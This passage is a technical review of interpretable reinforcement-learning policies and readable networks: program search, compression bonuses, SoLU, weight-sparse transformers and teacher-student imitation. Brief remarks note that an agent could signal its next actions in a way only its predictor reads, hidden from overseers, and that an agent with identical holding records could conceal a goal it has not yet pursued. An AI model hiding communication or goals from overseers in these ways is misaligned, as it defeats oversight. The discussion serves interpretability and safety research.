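Δ is the largest gap in expected future reward between the parts that hardening keeps and those it discards. γ is the discount factor, which is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100 · Δ · H, which is a weak guarantee at the target entropy, but in the experiments H ended far below the target, at no more than 2.4% of its maximum.

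The table gives average returns over three training runs. PPO is a standard algorithm for training networks.

| Task | Network (PPO) | VIPER tree | π-PRL blend | π-PRL hardened | π-PRL after more training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Mountain car | −99 | −97 | −173 | −179 | −172 | −111 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
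| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657 | −997 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL nearly matches the network on DoorKey. VIPER still does better than DiPRL on mountain car, in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. The networks did badly in the two robot tasks, so beating them there means little. Comparing DiPRL with π-PRL is more informative in those tasks because both use the same kind of program, and π-PRL lost over 800 points in both tasks when it hardened.

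The half-cheetah result also shows that low entropy doesn't ensure that the final program will behave like the blend. π-PRL's entropy on that task was already down to 0.4% of its maximum, so hardening discarded almost nothing, yet the return fell by about 1,100. The theory's limit on the loss covers only the discarded depths. It omits the switch from soft conditions to strict ones, which Hu and colleagues suggest caused the drop.

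The results are also sensitive to the strength of the penalty. With one weak fixed setting, hardening reduced the DoorKey score from 0.62 to 0.13. With a strong setting, hardening barely changed the score, from 0.92 to 0.91, but performance on lunar landing suffered because the blend had settled on a depth too early. Adjusting the strength automatically avoided both problems.

For cart-pole, one of the programs DiPRL found is a single rule that earns the maximum score of 500. It pushes the cart left if

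−0.16 − 0.31 · position − 2.1 · velocity − 6.6 · angle − 2.3 · angular velocity > 0

and right otherwise. If the pole leans or falls to the right, the sum gets smaller and the cart moves right, back under the pole. This is about as readable as a learned policy can be, although Hu and colleagues left tests with human readers to future work.

### Programs written by language models

In 2026, coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code, turned out to be much better at finding programs than earlier methods, which were poor at it. Much of the evidence for the traditional objection, that any program simple enough to read will be too weak for hard tasks, came from those earlier methods. A coding agent writes a policy, watches it play, looks for the cause of its failures and edits the code. The finished program runs without the language model.

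*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one such edit. An early program for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost with a score of −8. The record of the game showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The language model changed the target to the ball's current height plus five times its vertical velocity, so that the paddle moved towards where the ball was going. It also halved the margin within which the paddle stays still, from 8 pixels to 4. In the next game the program scored +18.

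That took seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play. A network trained for 20 million steps did even better at Pong. It also beat the programs at two of the other five Atari games but did worse at the remaining three. Revisions often made the program worse, and 72% of games scored below the best earlier program in the same run, so the method depends on saving the best version.

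In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let coding agents read the environment's source code. The resulting programs beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks, including team battles in the game StarCraft. On DoorKey they reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a method that learns its own model of the environment. Access to the source code makes this comparison of learning speed rather unfair, but it matters less for judging what programs can do, because the finished programs received the same observations as the networks. Some of their rules are also easy to follow. In one battle, a unit that attacks from a distance retreats when the nearest enemy close-combat fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after it has attacked.

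The hardest of these tasks is probably Craftax, a survival game in which an agent has up to 100,000 actions to gather resources, make tools and descend through dangerous floors. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had coding agents improve a single program over many rounds. When the agents judged each edit by the outcome of whole games, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of test games. When they had more detailed feedback, such as from resuming saved games to test an edit, it reached the last floor in 50.49%. A later version defeated the final boss in 28% of games.

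Programs have also done well in text games, cooperative games and control tasks. *AutoHarness* (2026) reports an average score of 0.870 for programs on 16 one-player text games, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort choosing every move itself. It leaves out two-player games because complete policies for them are much harder to write as code. In cooperative games, though, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) finds that programs written by coding agents were the best at working with independently produced partners in all three configurations tested. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which uses a language model to mutate and recombine control programs, reports performance competitive with reinforcement learning.

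Programs still do worse at precise physical control, at least when they have to learn from recordings. On nine locomotion datasets, the programs of Zhang and colleagues averaged 59.9, while the best conventional method averaged 80.6. On tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4, half the score of a network that simply copied the recorded actions. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs that reached the maximum score in the Atari game Breakout and matched common results for networks on two simulated robots. But in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration, the best run scored only 400 points, by playing back a fixed route of 86 short action sequences almost without reacting to the screen.

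These results largely refute the claim that programs are too weak. They are less decisive against the claim that *readable* programs are too weak, because several of the strongest programs are only partly readable. For the half-cheetah, one program by Zhang and colleagues chooses actions by kernel regression, a statistical formula that compares the current state with thousands of recorded ones. The code is short, but the behaviour comes from the data. The robot controllers that Weng describes simulate dozens of small adjustments at every step and carry out the start of the best one. A person can read that procedure but cannot work out its next action by hand. Ahmed and colleagues have the language model write features with clear meanings, such as body posture, but a random search sets the matrix of weights that turns those features into motor commands.

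### The case for deploying the program

If the agent runs the program itself, anything people establish about the program is true of the agent. Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this benefit in a simplified version of Pong, where the player has to keep a bouncing ball from hitting the floor. VIPER extracted a 31-node decision tree that played perfectly in tests. Verification software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

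The network didn't fail from that position, so if it had been deployed instead of the tree, the counterexample would have been a false alarm. Nor would a proof that the tree was safe have shown that the network was. Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network failed from some other position.

The counterexample led them to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they repaired the tree by adding one question at the top to choose a safer action there. After either this change or a slight lengthening of the paddle, the software proved in under five seconds that the player never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the box and its vertical speed stays within set limits. The proof shows that the ball always gets back to the upper half within 40 steps, and the same argument applies again from there, so the game never ends.

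Their other proofs establish less:

- **Atari Pong:** They had no exact model of the game's physics, so they couldn't prove that the 769-node tree wins. They tested robustness instead, which means finding how much the inputs can change before the action does. They did this at five random states, and it took under three seconds for each. For a comparable network, a specialized tool needed between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.
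- **Cart-pole, staying upright:** They proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step task, using a linear approximation of the physics.
- **Cart-pole, settling into balance:** The original tree and network both failed this stricter test despite perfect scores. A new tree, which copied a classical controller instead of a network, passed for starting points very close to balance, again with approximate physics.

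So even with a small program in hand, what people can prove depends on how well they can describe the world it acts in.

Rewarding imitability is also useful in fewer cases because developers can deploy the program itself. On the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree earned about 4% less return than the network. Many developers would accept that loss and deploy the tree, so they would need an easily imitated network only as a step towards producing it. The reward is more useful where the best available program performs much worse than the network, as with the robotic hand. But in those tasks a small program is also less likely to describe a good network accurately.

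### Unreadable inputs and long programs

A clear program can still depend on a system that is hard to understand. The 769-node Pong tree receives a few numbers for the position and motion of the ball and paddle, which other software extracts from the screen image. The Atari programs of Ahmed and colleagues likewise receive a list of objects from a separate tool. If a neural network does this job, a proof about the program establishes only what the agent will do given the network's output. When the network gets the ball's position wrong, the program still behaves as proved, but it chooses a move to suit the wrong position.

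Sometimes ordinary code can handle perception as well. Weng reports a version of the Breakout program that finds the ball and paddle by their colours and still reaches the maximum score. But he can't imagine anyone writing plain code that recognizes the thousand kinds of objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Programs are better suited to tasks whose inputs are already meaningful quantities. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, a program for running a factory chooses between standard scheduling rules using figures such as the share of machines that are free, each produced by a short calculation that people can check.

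Length is the other obstacle. After Gallego had coding agents reorganize the Craftax policy, its strategy took up 149 rules and 152 helper definitions in seven files, which depend on more code for maps, navigation and combat. The program checks the rules in order of priority and follows the first one that applies, so a reader can't tell when rule 120 takes effect without knowing when none of the 119 before it apply. The program also stores earlier observations, so the same screen can lead to different actions.

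The number of lines isn't a reliable guide to this difficulty. Weng argues that 500 lines in well-separated parts may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another, and that a program which only gains rules turns into a "big ball of mud". Gallego's reorganization, an attempt to separate the parts, moved 95% of the code's references to particular floors into the rules, so a reader interested in strategy can largely ignore the rest. To check that the reorganized program behaved the same as the original, the coding agents compared the two over 15.6 million decisions and found no differences. That is far better fidelity than any decision tree achieved under tree regularization, but the decisions came from 320 game worlds, and the two programs might still differ in others.

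## Short descriptions of behaviour and of mechanism

Tree regularization and program search both choose a kind of program in advance and look for the best one of that kind. A more general reward would favour any agent with a short description, in any form. The description could cover the agent's behaviour, meaning the actions it takes, or its mechanism, meaning the computation inside the network that produces those actions. Researchers have mostly worked on these separately, and an agent that is simple in one respect can be complicated in the other.

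### How short a description can be

The description length of a piece of data is the number of bits in an encoding from which a computer can restore the data exactly. A full list of a thousand pushes to the left takes a thousand symbols, but a program that prints "left" a thousand times takes one line. The Kolmogorov complexity of the data, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include an interpreter for another language.

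K can't serve directly as a training penalty, because no procedure can calculate it for every x. Trying all programs in order of length doesn't work, since some never stop and no general test can tell those from programs that are merely slow. K also ignores running time, so a short program that would run for longer than the age of the universe still counts as a simple description. Kt, a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed, adds a charge for time:

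Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂(steps p takes)

Suppose one program for x is 300 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million), while another is 200 bits long and takes 2²⁰⁰ steps. By K, the second program is better because it is shorter. By Kt, the first is better because its total is 320, compared with 400 for the second.

The commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* who wanted to penalize running time settled on Kt. Kt includes the time needed to run the program, but finding the program is usually much harder. One standard search runs all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It finds one that outputs x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. If Kt is 30, that is about a billion steps, which is easy for a computer. If Kt is 320, the search takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable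 universe, even if the program runs in only a million steps. A short, fast description can therefore exist but be infeasible to find, unless the data contain clues that allow a quicker search.

In practice, people use compressors to estimate description length, and these detect only particular kinds of regularity. If a compressor shrinks a record of actions to 50 bytes, the record has a description of 50 bytes plus the length of the decompressor, but if it fails, a short description may still exist in a form it can't detect. A shorter description also isn't always easier to learn from. For example, shorter written reasoning can be harder for another model to copy.

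### Rewarding compressible actions

LZ4 is an ordinary file compressor that replaces a repeated stretch of data with the distance back to the earlier copy and the length of the match. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) used LZ4 to reward agents for repetitive behaviour. They expected this to help agents find good policies sooner, because many control problems have repetitive solutions, such as the alternating leg movements of walking.

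Their agent, LZ-SAC, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the choice of actions along with success at the task. At each step t, LZ-SAC receives

r′ = r − α · [ log π(a|s) + ΔL ]

ΔL = compressed length of the recent actions with a added − compressed length without it

Here r is the task reward, and ΔL is how much the new action lengthens the compressed record, which is small when the action continues a pattern. The term log π(a|s) comes from SAC and rewards randomness, and α sets the weight of both terms. Because the actions are continuous numbers, the algorithm first rounds them down to hundredths so that tiny differences don't hide the repetition.

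A second agent, SPAC, replaces LZ4 with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones:

r′ = r − α · [ log π(a|s) − log φ(a | recent actions) ]

φ is the probability that the transformer gives to the action. Prediction and compression are closely related, because an ideal encoding spends −log₂(p) bits on an event of probability p. An action with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and an action with probability 1/1,024 costs ten.

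On average, the bracketed term in SPAC's formula is the KL divergence of the policy from the transformer's predictions, so SPAC is very close to the imitability proposal, with the transformer as the imitator. The main difference is that the transformer isn't given the state, so the agent is penalised for every reaction to its surroundings that can't be predicted from its past actions. Saanum and colleagues point out that the agent can reduce this penalty by seeking out states in which its actions will be predictable, or by acting in ways that signal to the transformer what it will do next. Such signals would interest an overseer, but the training doesn't make them readable to anyone except the transformer.

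Saanum and colleagues tested their agents on eight simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run and a fish swim, with five training runs of a million steps on each. They compared these agents with SAC and with MIRACLE, an agent that is penalised for departing from its own overall mix of actions, whatever their order. On most tasks LZ-SAC learned faster than both, often with a higher final return, and at worst it matched SAC. Weakening SAC's reward for randomness didn't close the gap, so the gain wasn't simply due to acting less randomly.

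SPAC was the best agent on two tasks, but in the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks it earned only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return. It had simplified its behaviour much more than LZ-SAC, holding some motors at a constant setting and switching others between two extremes. Its walker pushed itself along mostly with the left leg. Saanum and colleagues suggest that the transformer compresses the policy more than LZ4 does because the transformer has to learn each pattern before it can reward it, while LZ4 gives useful feedback from the start. SPAC earned the most return per bit of information used in choosing actions on five of the eight tasks, and LZ-SAC earned the most on the other three.

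LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every level of random noise added to observations, but this may not show that it is more robust. Noise cut its return to 28% of the noise-free value and SAC's to 30%, so LZ-SAC's lead could come mostly from its higher return without noise. SPAC and MIRACLE started with lower returns and lost a smaller share of them.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on prediction, the agents chose the first 15 actions of an episode normally, and then a sequence model generated the rest without seeing the state. The transformer generally earned the most reward. Saanum and colleagues also used LZ4 to generate actions, by favouring those that would compress well, and it came close to the transformer when the cheetah and the walker had to run. In such tasks, a few opening actions and a preference for repetition are enough to earn some of the reward without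 further observations.

Saanum and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful sequence model could learn to predict complicated behaviour, and the bonus would then no longer favour simplicity. They suggest also penalizing the description length of the sequence model's weights. The program class G needs a size limit for the same reason.

Later work has mostly extended the bonus beyond actions. In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward agents for making the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, compressible. Total correlation is the information saved by encoding a trajectory as a whole instead of each step separately. In practice, one network predicts the next state from the history and another predicts the next action, and the agent earns a bonus when both predict well. In simulated robot tasks, these agents moved more periodically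 than LZ-SAC agents, performed better, and coped better with noise and changes to the physics. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) goes back to shortening the description of action sequences, and reports a more regular walking gait than LZ-SAC's.

*Action abstractions for amortized sampling* (2024) gets compressible behaviour without rewarding it. It turns "chunks" of the agent's action sequences into new single actions, which makes later sequences shorter and learning faster. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its penalty to single actions. Like MIRACLE, it penalizes an agent for departing from its long-run action frequencies, and it interprets the penalty as the time needed to react. You et al. expect simple trajectories to be more interpretable as well, but they measured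 return, robustness and regularity, and didn't test how well people could predict the agents.

### Two test cases

Imagine an agent that sets a motor to one of 200 levels at each step, using a pseudorandom number generator:

x ← (1103515245 · x + 12345) mod 2³¹

level = 200 · x / 2³¹, rounded down

These two lines and the starting value of x completely describe the agent, so anyone who has them can predict every action. But the sequence contains hardly any long repeats, so LZ4 can barely compress it, and LZ-SAC would give it about the same bonus as a truly random sequence. A learned sequence model might find the pattern in such a crude generator. If the agent instead used a good cryptographic generator with a secret 128-bit key, the program would still be short and fast, but no known method would find the key much faster than trying up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

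This mistake may not matter much for oversight, because an overseer without the key can't predict the agent either and can reasonably treat it as unpredictable. A bigger problem arises with policies that are easy to read, such as the single rule that balances the pole on a cart. If random gusts of wind shake the cart, the pushes needed to keep the pole up are irregular too, so the record of them compresses badly even though the rule is as simple as before. A bonus computed from actions alone would penalize this policy and favour one that ignored some of the gusts.

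Compression can also make a complicated agent look simple. Suppose a trading agent has held the same shares for 250 days, so its record is "hold" 250 times and LZ4 reduces it to a few bytes. The agent might be a program that always holds, or one that forecasts every price each morning, considers thousands of trades and finds that none is worth the fee. Both would earn the same bonus because their records are identical. They would act differently on the first day that a profitable trade appeared, but an overseer could not tell from the record which agent was running. The agent could be holding for almost any reason, including a goal that it has had no chance to pursue.

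Testing both agents on invented price histories would probably expose the difference, because it would examine each agent's policy and not just one record of it. But even an agent that held in every possible market might do so through an elaborate calculation whose parts always cancelled out. A complete and simple description of an agent's behaviour therefore does not determine how its network produces that behaviour. Simplifying the mechanism requires a method that acts on the network's internals.

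### SoLU and the features it hid

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internals to work out what computation it performs. An obvious place to start is the neuron, which combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. In language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons, so several features have to share each neuron. If this is right, a neuron-by-neuron description of the network would be long and confusing even if every feature were simple.

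Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, an early attempt at Anthropic to build language models that are easier to take apart, changed the function that computes the activations:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values entering a layer's neurons. Softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Large values therefore suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training towards putting each feature in its own neuron.

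SoLU alone made neurons much more readable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance by adding layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. With this change, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

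To test readability, the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at text on which it fired strongly and deciding whether one rule could explain at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the neurons passed with SoLU and about 35% without it. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers didn't know why the benefit shrank, though larger models may represent ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognize.

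The layer normalization that restored performance also seems to have allowed superposition to return. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but if no stronger feature is present, the normalization makes it large again. Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalization than before it, though the check was informal and the person doing it knew which examples were which.

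Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to read but probably made others harder to see than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at activations before the rescaling could easily believe they understood everything. The researchers still thought SoLU was an improvement, because they understood many more features than before.

They later became more pessimistic about the readability test and added a note to the paper. The test used only strong activations, and a neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly may respond to many things when it fires weakly. They found that strong activations were an especially poor guide once designers began optimizing them to look clean.

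### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse training shortens the description of the mechanism more directly, by removing most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

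They measured readability by the size of circuits, meaning the smallest parts of a network that can do a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure froze as many of the network's activations as it could at their average values while keeping the error below a target. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network couldn't easily replace it.

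The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another detects the mark's type. Ten layers later, an attention head, the part of a transformer that carries information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A circuit for closing lists shows why the mechanism can be worth knowing even when the behaviour looks simple. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two square brackets. The sparse model detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because extra text lowers the average, and in their tests the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made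 the same mistake. Gao and colleagues could also make the sparse model write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. A decision tree fitted to ordinary examples would probably have shown only the rule "close nested lists with two brackets".

Gao and colleagues examined circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. The main parts of the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought tracing the circuit would be difficult for someone who didn't already know which task to look for. In more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over neurons that also did other work.

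Shorter descriptions weren't always more readable. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the network became more capable and easier to read. Specifying which of N weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ · log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights, so the larger network needs a slightly longer description. It is easier to read because fewer connections meet at each neuron.

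Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar change involving colons had a weaker effect. They suggest applying this technique to narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

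Small circuits don't guarantee that individual weights have clear functions, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They deleted a weight, found the text on which its removal changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, cover no more than half of the text, and keep working on new text.

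About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% passed in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The rate was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the story model, and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still have no short rule of this kind.

### Interpretability in late 2026

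Sparse models have stayed small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed for interpretability methods, have five layers and are trained on very simple children's stories.

Several researchers have questioned whether networks need special training to be readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. His best example is an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after the network was given architectural improvements that other people had introduced for better learning, with no change in its size or training data. Tigges, Kowal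 and others (2026), his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and that people can predict when they fire.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron helps produce the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the inputs seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

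If these results hold up, a reward for readable neurons has less to add than it seemed to in 2022. But even with readable neurons, a description won't be short if the model uses too many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models had to keep for each token, or piece of text, to limit the rise in their prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

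Two leading laboratories have also moved away from trying to describe whole mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is the need to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and other systems. A partial account of what a model was "thinking" when it acted can help with both long before anyone has a complete description of the network.

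## Teachers rewarded for what a student can copy

Robotics researchers often train one agent so that another network can copy it. They train a teacher in simulation, giving it information that a real robot would lack, such as the exact distance to every obstacle. A student then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from the inputs the robot will have, usually camera images. This is much faster than training the student on images by trial and error, but the best teacher may be impossible for a student to copy. Some researchers therefore reward the teacher for behaviour that the student can match, which is the imitability proposal with a student network in place of a simple program.

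### The imitation gap

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing et al., 2024) shows the problem with a maze in the middle of a grid, surrounded by a strip of empty cells. A winding path leads through the maze, and every other cell in it is lava, which ends the episode. The agent earns 10 for reaching the target and 0.5 for each new cell of the path. The teacher can tell path from lava, so it goes through the maze. The student sees both as "occupied", so it can learn that the teacher steps onto some occupied cells and avoids others, but not which ones. Students that copied the teacher's recorded actions failed to follow it, as did students trained with DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher labels the states the student reaches.

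A larger student network wouldn't help, because the missing fact isn't in the student's input. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that the best possible imitator takes an average:

π_student(a|o) = the average of π_teacher(a|s) over all states s that give the student the observation o

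An average of good policies can be a bad policy. Suppose an agent faces four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a code, which is the same in every episode. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide −2, in positions that change each episode. A teacher that knows the positions always earns 2. A student that can't see them but copies the teacher opens one of the three doors at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. The student could have earned 1 by learning the code, but it never sees the code because the teacher never uses it.

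The gap can also appear when there is nothing to explore. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example in which a reward of 2 is behind the left door in half of all episodes, and a reward of 1 is behind the right door in the other half. A teacher that knows where the reward is averages 1.5. A student that copies the teacher without knowing this opens each door half the time and averages 0.75, though it would average 1 by always opening the left door. The student can't tell from the teacher's actions that the left door is worth more, because the teacher opens both doors equally often.

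### Adding the student to the teacher's objective

Most earlier remedies left the teacher as it was and gave the student extra reinforcement learning. Messikommer and colleagues change the teacher. They start from a known limit on how much return a student can lose:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ C · √ε

Here ε is a ceiling on the average KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action probabilities, in the states the teacher visits. C is a constant that depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward. Rearranging the formula shows that the student's return is at least J(teacher) − C · √ε. A developer who wants a good student can raise this minimum by increasing the teacher's return or by reducing the divergence. Messikommer and colleagues therefore train the teacher to maximize

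the average, over the teacher's states and actions, of r(s,a) − KL(π_teacher‖π_student)

Subtracting the divergence instead of its square root departs from the limit, but the divergence is zero exactly when its square root is. In practice, the divergence also gets an adjustable weight. The result is very close to the formula J(π) − λ · Δ(π) from the first section, with the current student as the imitator.

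The teacher's weights affect the divergence in two ways, because they determine both where the teacher goes and what it does there. The gradient has a term for each:

gradient = ∫ ∇p(τ) · [R(τ) − D(τ)] dτ − ∫ p(τ) · ∇D(τ) dτ

τ is a trajectory, p(τ) is its probability under the teacher, R(τ) is its return, and D(τ) is the sum of the divergences along it. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning with the divergence subtracted from the reward, so it steers the teacher away from states where the student can't match it. The second leaves the trajectories alone and pulls the teacher's action probabilities towards the student's in the states along them.

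The first term has to be the main reason the teacher avoids the maze. Suppose the teacher is certain which of two cells is safe, and the student gives each a probability of one half. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69. Messikommer and colleagues gave it a weight of 1.9 in this task, so the step brings a penalty of about 1.3 and a reward of at most 0.5 for a new path cell. The teacher gets more reward by staying out of the maze. The second term alone would only make the teacher as uncertain as the student about where the lava is.

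The penalty depends on what the student would do in each state, so calculating it directly would require a camera image at every step. Messikommer and colleagues avoid this with a third network, the proxy student, which receives the teacher's observations and predicts the student's action. Training repeats three phases. The teacher acts and collects penalized rewards, then both gradient terms update its weights, and finally the student learns to match the teacher while the proxy learns to match the student. Only the last phase needs images, and only for a sample of states. In a robot-arm task, 128 of the 4,096 parallel simulations produced images.

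The surrogate in tree regularization served a similar purpose, but it took every weight of the main network as input. The proxy takes the teacher's observations instead, so a larger teacher doesn't require a larger proxy.

### Results in the maze, the air and the kitchen

With the penalty, the maze teacher walked around the outside to the target. It gave up the rewards along the path, but its student reached the target in every test run. Here, the designers wanted the teacher to avoid situations in which the student fails, because they will deploy the student rather than the teacher.

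In the second task, a drone has to fly past four pillars. The teacher knows where the pillars are, while the student has a camera with a limited field of view. Every teacher succeeded in more than 98% of flights. Students that copied a fixed teacher's recorded actions succeeded in only 5%, students trained with DAgger in 8%, and students trained with the full method in 46%. The same networks reached 38% without the terms that adapt the teacher to the student, so much of the improvement came from other parts of the design, such as the final layers that the teacher and student share. These are averages of only three training runs, and the 38% varied by about 11 points between runs.

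The change in how the drone flew is clearer. The average angle between the camera's direction and the direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, and more pillars came into view. The teacher doesn't use the camera and the task reward doesn't depend on it, so the drone learned to point the camera closer to its direction of flight only because the student relies on it.

In the third task, a robot arm opens a drawer while a nearby camera records it. Ordinary teachers moved the arm in front of the handle, which hid it from the student. Teachers trained with the new objective kept the handle visible, in one case by reaching down from above, and student success rose from 61% to 88%. All the teachers opened the drawer every time, but those trained with the new objective also earned a higher return, perhaps because they learned to grasp the handle at the first attempt.

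Messikommer and colleagues also tested the two gradient terms separately on the drawer task. Students succeeded 74% of the time when the teacher's training used only the direct pull towards the student, and 47% when it used only the penalty in the reward, with very large differences between runs. The smallest penalty weight they tried gave the best result, 95%. Unlike the maze, the drawer task mainly required the teacher to change how it acted.

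### How much the limit on lost return guarantees

The limit that motivates this objective is a weak guarantee. In full, it is

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

r_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a step can give, and γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and a divergence of 0.0001, which is very small. Then (1 − γ)² is 0.0001 and √ε is 0.01, so the limit is 2.83 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or about 283. But returns in this setting can only lie between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ by more than 200, and the formula guarantees nothing. To guarantee a gap below 10, the divergence must be below about 0.000000125.

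If the teacher always takes one definite action, a divergence of 0.0001 means the student departs from it about once in 10,000 steps. The stricter figure allows one departure in 8 million. A student that gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9 would have a divergence of about 0.1, and the formula would give a limit of about 9,200. That probability is close to the agreement that tree regularization typically achieved.

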